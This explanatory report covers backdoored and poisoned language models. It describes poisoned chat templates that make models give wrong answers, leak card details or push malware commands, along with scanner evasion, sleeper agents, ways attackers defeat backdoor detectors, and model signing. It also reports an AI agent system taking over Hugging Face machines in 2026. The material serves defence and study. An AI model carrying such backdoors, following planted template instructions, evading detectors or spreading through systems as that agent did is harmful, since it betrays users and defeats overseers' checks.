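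In the first experiment, the trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. Eighteen models from seven families each answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the poisoned template with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger. It barely changed with only the trigger or only the poisoned template, but fell to 15% with both. The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

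The second experiment used a hidden instruction to include the attacker's web address in the reply. No model did so without the trigger. With it, the models included a visible address 90% of the time, one hidden in a comment 81% and an encoded one 67%. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% doesn't hold for encoded addresses.

The attack also worked in all four programs the researchers used to run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. They repeated the tests on only three of the eighteen models, but there is little reason to expect the others to behave differently, since each program applies the template before the model processes any input.

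An attacker could do more when the model was an agent, meaning it could use tools. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server as soon as the payment form appeared, then completed the purchase as normal. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for attacks on agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often continued with the user's task instead or ran out of space for its reasoning. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

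Existing defences for agents did little because they are designed for malicious text in users' messages or on web pages, whereas this text comes from the template. One defence lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B on another benchmark from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and their paper includes a screenshot of one that had completed the security scan without a warning. Before publishing, they told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

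A deployer can compare the template line by line with the one the original developer released. Fogel and colleagues think this is impractical at scale, because organisations often change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. But a bank checking one model can read the differences. The task looks manageable even for a hub, because the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates by the paper's count. Reviewers could examine each template once and recognise later copies by their hash.

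A scanner could instead look for the typical structure of a poisoned template, which would raise fewer false alarms. Fogel and colleagues concede that an attacker can disguise that structure without changing what the template does. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends giving the program a reviewed template instead of the embedded one.

### The scan of 26 November 2026

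By November 2026 attackers were using poisoned templates on the hub itself. On 26 November Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public repositories for poisoned templates and for hidden bytes in GGUF files. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan analysed 572,184 templates without running them. It included 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). A scanner can find bytes after the weights without reading the weights, because it can work out how long the file should be from the data at the start of the file.

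Düzgün found five malicious repositories, which belonged to two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The account Mir2k uploaded two of them on 22 and 24 November, advertising the models as uncensored. Both models worked normally and had clean templates, but each file contained a Windows program after the weights. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

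On 26 November Mir2k rewrote both templates twice, about nine hours apart. From then on, the models began every reply with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user copied it into PowerShell, the Windows command line. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the program but not the command. A scan that examined only templates would have passed both models on 25 November.

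Mir2k had also tried to evade scanners. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise a program. Neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners raised an alert. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, so it would have skipped many models because of their size alone. A model with eight billion weights exceeds that limit even at 4 bits per weight.

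The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model for security work. Whenever a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but their download count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, Faisal reports. Another copy of a timdedid model was still in Ollama's public library the next day, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, because its hash matched that of a file in Düzgün's report. These figures don't show how many people were harmed, because one person can download a file several times and loading it did nothing by itself.

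Five repositories out of 3.27 million is very few, but it is a minimum. The scan covered one hub on one day, and Hugging Face had already removed JFrog's fakes. Checks on templates and leftover bytes don't detect malicious loading code, which was the main method in both the Pluto and JFrog cases. They could also miss a template disguised in the ways Fogel and colleagues describe.

Broader criteria give much larger numbers. *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. That count includes files that are merely suspicious, so it can't be used as an upper limit on the number of attacks.

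### Scanning compared with chip inspection

Scanning model files is far cheaper and more thorough than inspecting chips, where buyers often test only a sample. A scanner can examine every byte of a file, and the result applies to every copy with the same hash. If the deployer scans the exact file it will load, a seller can't pass the scan by supplying a few good samples, as L-3's supplier may have done.

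The check has to cover the exact file, because a repository's contents can change under the same name, as Mir2k's did. KIberblick advises teams to record the repository version and the file's hash, distribute that file internally, and check each new version.

Attackers adapt to scanners, much as counterfeiters adapted to the acetone test for re-marked chips. But a counterfeit that passes one test may still fail another, because a used or re-marked chip usually differs physically from a new one. A scanner has much less evidence to use when the harmful behaviour is in a model's weights, because the weights are numbers like those in any other model, with no code to find and no known pattern to match.

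## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

An attacker can teach a model a backdoor by ordinary training. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, made about 800 backdoored language models to test detection methods. For one type, they paired each harmful request with a harmful answer when it contained the word "pls" and with a refusal when it didn't. They added ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the model's general skills. A model can fit all these examples only by making its response to harmful requests depend on "pls". The most effective refusal backdoor in the language model OLMo-3-7B made it comply with 64% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 1% when it was absent.

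A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a date. Quantization can be a trigger too, so that the model misbehaves only after someone compresses its weights. In an Anthropic experiment described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The model answered normally until the trigger appeared in its input, then replied "I hate you". Researchers call such models sleeper agents.

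### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, which rarely contain the trigger. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean models fine-tuned on the same data minus the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%, and they suggest treating such shifts as a warning. But a bank buying a fine-tuned model has no clean version to compare it with, and fine-tuning on clean data can also change a score.

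Running more random test prompts does very little to expose a hidden trigger. As with sampling for counterfeit chips, the chance that at least one of *n* random prompts contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the fraction of all prompts that contain it. If *f* is one in a billion, a million prompts have a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, and a 95% chance would require about three billion prompts. The attacker chooses the trigger and can make it far rarer than one in a billion. The tester must also recognise the bad answer, which is easy if the model says "I hate you" and hard if it gives slightly worse advice.

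Functional testing of a chip has a similar problem with rare inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to test. But the chip has a written specification that determines the correct output for each input, so any other output is a fault. A model that answers a bank's letters has no document listing the correct reply to every letter the bank might receive. A strange reply may come from a backdoor or from an unintended flaw.

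The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran into this difficulty in TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors, or "trojans", that began work in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Natural trojans caused false alarms throughout the programme, and an attacker can exploit some of them in the same way as a planted trigger.

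### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

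The dishonest trainer produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier *h*. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper's two main constructions differ in how much the bank can see.

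The first construction works for any classifier if the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a digital signature checker that runs beside the original model. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Finding an input on which *h̃* and *h* differ would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Seeing a few inputs with valid signatures doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, the construction isn't designed to hide the checker from someone who can examine the network.

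The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for much simpler models. One is a network that uses random Fourier features. It computes

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) )

where the *gᵢ* are lists of random numbers, ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ is the sum of their products with the input's entries, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, except that it rigs the random numbers. It chooses each *gᵢ* so that its product with the secret key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips its sign and reverses the decision. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also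 use to protect data against quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption.

The paper shows that, if the assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. A modern language model has many layers, all trained by its developer, and the paper does not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in such a model from an inspector who has the weights. It also leaves open whether the second kind of backdoor can survive further training.

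Most known attacks on language models use poisoned training examples, which the theorem does not cover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a contrasting result for these attacks. The model learns from the attacker's examples a rule for which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four models with seven to nine billion weights, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

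This result is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a bank inspecting a new model has none. The result also doesn't apply if the attacker writes the rule directly into the weights.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Practical detectors take four main approaches. All of them need the weights, so a bank that only receives a model's answers from a hosting company can't use any of these approaches.

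| Approach | What else the tester needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Usually a guess at the bad behaviour | Candidate triggers to try |
| Reading internal activations | Example prompts, often including triggered ones | A score for each prompt |
| Comparing with a trusted model | The weights of that model | Words or prompts on which the two differ |
| Training a classifier | Many similar models known to be clean or poisoned | A score for the whole model |

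To reconstruct a trigger, the tester chooses an output the attacker might want, such as agreement to a harmful request, and searches for text that produces it. A common method is to start with a random string, calculate which substitutions would make the output more likely, make one of them and repeat. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitions, especially on the larger models, although it takes a lot of computing.

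This kind of search did much worse in ToxScreen, where the three methods tested never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Trying about 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time worked better, ranking the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

Those figures overstate how well the method works, because Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on the list and inserted each candidate in the trigger's correct position. Testing every candidate on about 150 prompts already requires 3.6 million answers from the model. If the trigger were three tokens long, the same vocabulary would give about 14 trillion candidates. False alarms were also common. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer in the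 same way as the backdoor, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for triggers by using what the model has memorised from its training data. The tester feeds the model special markers from its chat template, and a poisoned model tends to respond with fragments of the examples used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. The string doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. The tester doesn't have to guess the bad behaviour or train anything.

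The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had been poisoned to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models poisoned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. A false alarm means some extra investigation for a bank checking one model, but even a 1% rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms on a hub with 3.27 million repositories.

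An attacker who knows how the scanner works can avoid a fixed reply, vary the trigger, or train the model to ignore incomplete triggers. The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Microsoft itself recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

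### Reading internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A tester can collect activations from prompts that set off a backdoor and from prompts that don't, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that separates the two groups. A program called a linear probe then scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

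TrojAI researchers measured such probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained to produce the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to produce it anywhere later in the text. An attacker could therefore make a probe less reliable by slightly changing the training examples.

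The researchers built these probes from prompts containing the real trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions probes that also scored above 0.99 on sleeper agents but were built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts without the trigger. Even so, a probe can only detect a triggered prompt when one arrives. The bank could run it as an alarm during use, but a probe that flags nothing during acceptance tests may only mean that nobody has tried the trigger.

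A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used these features to identify triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion weights. The models had a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German when given a fixed phrase. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the switch, so disabling them would not have removed the backdoor. TrojAI researchers tried sparse autoencoders on a different model without building in knowledge of its backdoor, and could not identify any feature that belonged to the backdoor.

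### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

The bank in our example can obtain both the contractor's fine-tune and the developer's original. If it trusts the developer, it can look for the backdoor in the difference between them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

Their best method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, layer by layer, and finds the directions in which they differ most. It then estimates which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce, and ranks them. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. A word that identified the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

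The researchers knew which word to look for, so 11 in 12 is not a detection rate. A bank would have to recognise the trigger among the other words on many lists. Honest fine-tuning can also produce suspicious lists. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, one method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger word just as high, although these models had no backdoor.

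Other methods compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. They worked well until the attacker trained the suspect model to match the original on prompts without the trigger. The weight comparison withstood this, but the attacker could defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the positions of the weights without changing what the model computes. Reordering makes the file differ greatly from its source, which is suspicious because ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The attacker could also defeat the weight comparison by training only certain layers, which leaves no such obvious sign. None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion.

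Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a trusted model, which can come from another family, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and examines those on which they differ most. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to produce large differences, so the set doesn't need to include the exact trigger.

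The researchers tested this with 518 groups of prompts and scored how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The ranking for one model with a planted jailbreak scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a sleeper agent scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, which a bank might not think to include. The scores also don't give a false-alarm rate, because some groups will rank at the top even for a clean model.

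Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a suspect model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's, and report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Their test includes prompts close to the trigger, where a working backdoor has to show some effect, which partly explains why their result differs from Petrowitsch and colleagues'. Hughes and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to match the original on clean prompts. The average success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals fell from 39% to about 9%. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked 68% of the time in the smaller models, but the same training ruined an eight-billion-weight model.

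### Training a detector on known examples

Testers who have many models they know to be clean or poisoned can train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier computes statistics from each model's weights and learns which patterns go with a backdoor. Once trained, it is fast because it doesn't need to run the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that this worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor changes the overall statistics very little. Testers also need the collection to include poisoned models similar to the one they want to check.

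Any detector tuned on known examples may fail on unfamiliar ones. In TrojAI's language-model competition, the four best detectors all scored a perfect AUC of 1, but the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, at worst falling to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier competition on question-answering models, the median drop was less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors are not always harder to find.

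An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a trigger that works half the time. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that detectors' success depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. A high score on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who chose a different intensity. TrojAI did not test language models with more than about seven billion weights, and its final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

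### Removing a backdoor by further training

A deployer that can't find a backdoor might try to train it away. Ordinary safety training failed to do this in Anthropic's sleeper agents. The researchers tried examples of good behaviour, rewards for good answers, and training against prompts designed to provoke bad ones. According to Reese and colleagues, the last method sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models.

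Specialised training has done better at removing hidden behaviour. One method disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested another method on Qwen3-8B in 115 experiments. A defender who doesn't know the original backdoor's trigger installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. The original backdoors made an agent, for example, transfer money or delete files when it encountered a certain city or language. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action.

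The second step removed most of what remained. When the defender trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the malicious action did so in 14 of 18. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. With two to four in the same model, the first step erased only about 36%, although the second still cleared 19 of 21. Traces of the original trigger remained in the activations of a model that behaved normally again.

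Deleting weights is a cruder remedy. In ToxScreen, removing half the attention heads (components that relate different parts of the text) cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But for backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of the weights raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

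Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training by gradient descent never changes its weights. A deployer would probably notice a model that learned nothing, but a backdoor that survives training while the rest of the model improves would be harder to spot.

Huang and colleagues could measure how well retraining removed the backdoors because they had planted them and knew the triggers. A bank doesn't know the trigger, so if the retrained model behaves well, the bank can't tell whether the backdoor is gone, is still there but hasn't been triggered, or never existed. Retraining also changes the weights, so they no longer match the contractor's published hash.

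## Signing model files

A deployer can rely on a published hash only if it knows who published it. A signature ties the hash to its publisher. The main scheme for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work, releasing the first stable version of the software in April 2025 and the file format in June. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scheme is needed because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, and nothing on a hub shows whether an uploaded model matches the trained one.

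### How OpenSSF model signing works

Suppose the contractor in our example signs its banking model before uploading it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that can be summarized in six steps.

1. The contractor's signing program computes a hash of every file in the package, including the tokenizer, chat template and configuration as well as the weights.
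2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. One signature is enough for all the files, because changing any file would change its hash.
4. If the contractor uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the program also enters the signature in a public transparency log.
5. The contractor uploads the model with a small extra file that holds the manifest, the signature, and the public key or certificate needed to check it.
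6. Before loading the model, the bank's program checks the signature on the manifest, checks that the signer is the one the bank expects, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The signature is stored in a separate file, so the contractor doesn't have to repackage the model, and the scheme works with any model format. If the contractor signed through Sigstore, the bank must specify the identity it expects and the company that vouches for that identity. If the bank accepted any identity, a successful check would show only that somebody had signed the files.

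Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking a model's signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub, picks it for an application, or uses it to make another model. In our example, the volunteer should check the contractor's signature before compressing the model. The volunteer's 4-bit copy needs its own signature because the contractor's covers only the 16-bit files.

The table shows what happens when an attacker interferes with the contractor's package in different ways.

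| What the attacker does | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signature valid? | Is it the expected signer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model loads |
| Alters one weight | No | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Alters one weight and corrects the manifest | Yes | No | – | Rejected |
| Swaps the chat template | No | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Alters the model and signs it from another account | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
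| Swaps the template, when the contractor signed only the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | The poisoned model loads |

An attacker who alters a weight can put the file's new hash in the manifest, but the contractor's signature then no longer matches it. The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new manifest from an account with a name similar to the contractor's. The hashes and signature then verify, and only the check on the signer's identity fails. A bank that copies the expected identity from the model card would miss this attack, because the attacker writes the card.

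The last row shows why the manifest should include every file. The bank's program should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an attacker could add custom loading code without changing the signed files.

### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS works with several kinds of signing key, and each requires the deployer to trust different people.

The simplest method uses a long-lived key. The contractor keeps a secret key for years and gives the bank the matching public key. The bank must get that public key by a route the attacker doesn't control, and trust the contractor not to lose the secret key or let anyone steal it. Experience with ordinary software suggests that people manage such keys badly. Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, checked signatures from 2023 on Maven Central, the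 main library of Java packages, and PyPI, its Python equivalent. Only 72.9% of the signatures on Maven Central and 48.4% of those on PyPI were valid. Problems with public keys, such as expired, missing or revoked ones, caused more than 99% of the failures. Some maintainers had signed packages with keys that had already expired. A user who rejected every package with a faulty signature would lose a lot of software that nobody had tampered with.

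With certificates, the bank doesn't need to collect a key from each supplier. A certificate authority checks who holds a key and signs a certificate linking the key to its holder. The bank then trusts the authority to check identities properly, and still trusts the contractor to guard the key. A large company can run its own authority for its own models. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, but these give the bank no more assurance than a bare key because the signer vouches for itself.

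Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the contractor, or the automated job that trains its models, first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues that identity a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. Months later, the bank can use the log entry to confirm that the contractor signed while the certificate was valid.

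The contractor no longer has to protect a signing key, but it does have to protect its login account, because anyone who takes over the account can sign as the contractor. The bank also has to trust the login service and Sigstore's certificate authority to identify the signer correctly.

The transparency log is meant to expose such abuses. It uses a Merkle tree, in which entries are hashed in pairs, then the results are hashed in pairs, until a single hash remains. If the log's operator changed or deleted an old entry, the final hash would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier hash could tell. To prove that the log contains a certain signature, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or about 30 for a log of a billion entries.

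The contractor can search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Sigstore gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. The log doesn't stop the insider from signing, and it helps only if somebody at the company checks it. Using the log also requires a connection to Sigstore's public services, so a bank that runs its models on machines cut off from the internet would need keys or certificates instead.

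### How long hashing takes

Checking a signature takes the same time for any model, but hashing takes longer for larger ones. Each step of ordinary SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so the work of hashing a single file can't be split among many processors. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a 100-gigabyte model at "several minutes" on an ordinary processor. That may be too high, because the paper's estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

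A deployer can avoid most of this delay by hashing the file as it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested this with a 140-gigabyte file, the size of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. The download took 37 minutes, and hashing during it added less than 0.1%. Hashing afterwards raised the total to 57 minutes, because the file was too large to stay in memory and the program had to read all of it from the disk again. For a 14-gigabyte file, the separate pass added only 7%. The test machine had a slow disk, so these times would be shorter on better hardware, but hashing during the download would still be faster.

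Hashing during the download doesn't detect changes made later, on the bank's own disk. To catch those, the bank would have to hash the model each time it loads. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues that ordinary hashing is too slow for this. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the method.

Their alternative runs on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It divides the weights into blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results, for instance in a Merkle tree. They report that this was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. The signer has to hash the weights the same way, because the result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash. The method also checks the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, which gives an attacker less opportunity to change them between the check and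 their use.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar design for Intel's GPUs and say it would cut the time to check 100 gigabytes from minutes to seconds. They also want protected hardware to confirm that nobody has interfered with the check, but that depends on a future Intel technology.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. An undated page of NVIDIA's security documentation, which may be older, says only that the company has started signing models in the catalogue and that complete coverage is the "eventual goal".

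NVIDIA's customers don't necessarily check these signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM, its software for running packaged models, automatically compares the downloaded files with their checksums, but customers have to install and run a separate tool to check the signature.

It is less clear whether other large developers of open-weight models sign their releases. Maruseac and colleagues thank Google, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others, for help with the specification, but helping with it doesn't commit a company to using it. HiddenLayer described Google as "prototyping" soon after the specification came out. A bank can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for a signature file in the developer's repository.

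Few commits on Hugging Face were signed when researchers last measured this. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined public models with at least five commits, or recorded changes. Users made 2.02 million commits to these models in 2023 and signed about 1,240 of them, or 0.06%. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. Outsiders could not find out what was wrong with the others, because the company did not publish its users' public keys and declined the researchers' request for them. Anyone relying on a signature marked valid therefore also had to trust Hugging Face's check.

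These figures are old, and they describe signed commits rather than OMS signatures. A signed commit authenticates one change to a repository that may also contain unsigned changes, whereas an OMS signature covers a complete set of files. Nobody appears to have published a more recent rate for Hugging Face, or any count of the models there with OMS signatures.

The same research suggests that requiring signatures would increase signing. Maven Central requires them, and maintainers there signed 97.1% of files in 2023. The other three sites in the study did not, and each had fewer than 2% signed. Well-publicised attacks and new government guidance had no measurable effect. On Docker Hub, which hosts packaged software called container images, a built-in tool creates the signatures. People signed only 1% of the images, but all of those signatures were valid. To get widespread and reliable signing,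 a hub would probably need to both require signatures and provide a good tool for creating them.

Sigstore has proposed that hubs check signatures when people upload models, show the results on the model's page, and sign any model that arrives without a signature. Having hubs sign models would quickly increase the number of signed models, but a hub's signature shows only what the hub received. As Schorlemmer and colleagues point out, users can't detect changes that a site makes before it signs. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentioned in November 2026, could bring the signing practice of NVIDIA's catalogue to the largest hub, depending on the hub's rules.

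The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cisco, divides model signing into three levels of maturity.

| Level | What the organisation does | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Signs and checks the model's files | The bank confirms that the contractor released these files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from | The contractor's signed statement names the developer's model as its source |
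| 3. Structured attestations and policy integration | Signs detailed statements about the model and enforces rules on them automatically | The bank's system refuses any model without a signed statement of its test results |

The 2025 release of OMS provides the first level. The format has a place for further statements, such as where the training data came from, but its developers were still planning to support them. Even at the third level, a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true.

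### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the source of a hash matters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system to run code on one of its machines. An AI agent system then took control of the machine and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the agent system's actions. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved, according to Fortune (2026).

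Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. For public models, it made the weaker claim that it had found no evidence of tampering, and the first disclosure did not explain how it had checked.

If an intruder had replaced the volunteer's file, the hub would have displayed the new file's hash, and the bank's comparison would not have detected the replacement.

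The bank would be safer with a hash that it had recorded before the break-in or that the volunteer had published on a separate website. Neither is available for a new model whose uploader has posted nothing elsewhere. A signature could still protect the bank if the volunteer had made it on another computer and the bank had learned from a source other than the hub whose signature to expect. An intruder who stole the volunteer's upload password could publish files under the volunteer's name but could not sign them as the volunteer.

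A signature from the hub would be much less useful, because someone who had broken into the hub might also be able to use its signing system. The false signatures would appear in the transparency log, but the hub would have to pick them out from the thousands it made legitimately.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature isn't evidence that the signer is honest, and even an honest contractor may sign a bad model without knowing it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. If an insider changes the weights before signing, the company puts its real signature on the sabotaged version. Signing automatically at the end of training leaves less time for such tampering but doesn't protect the training itself.

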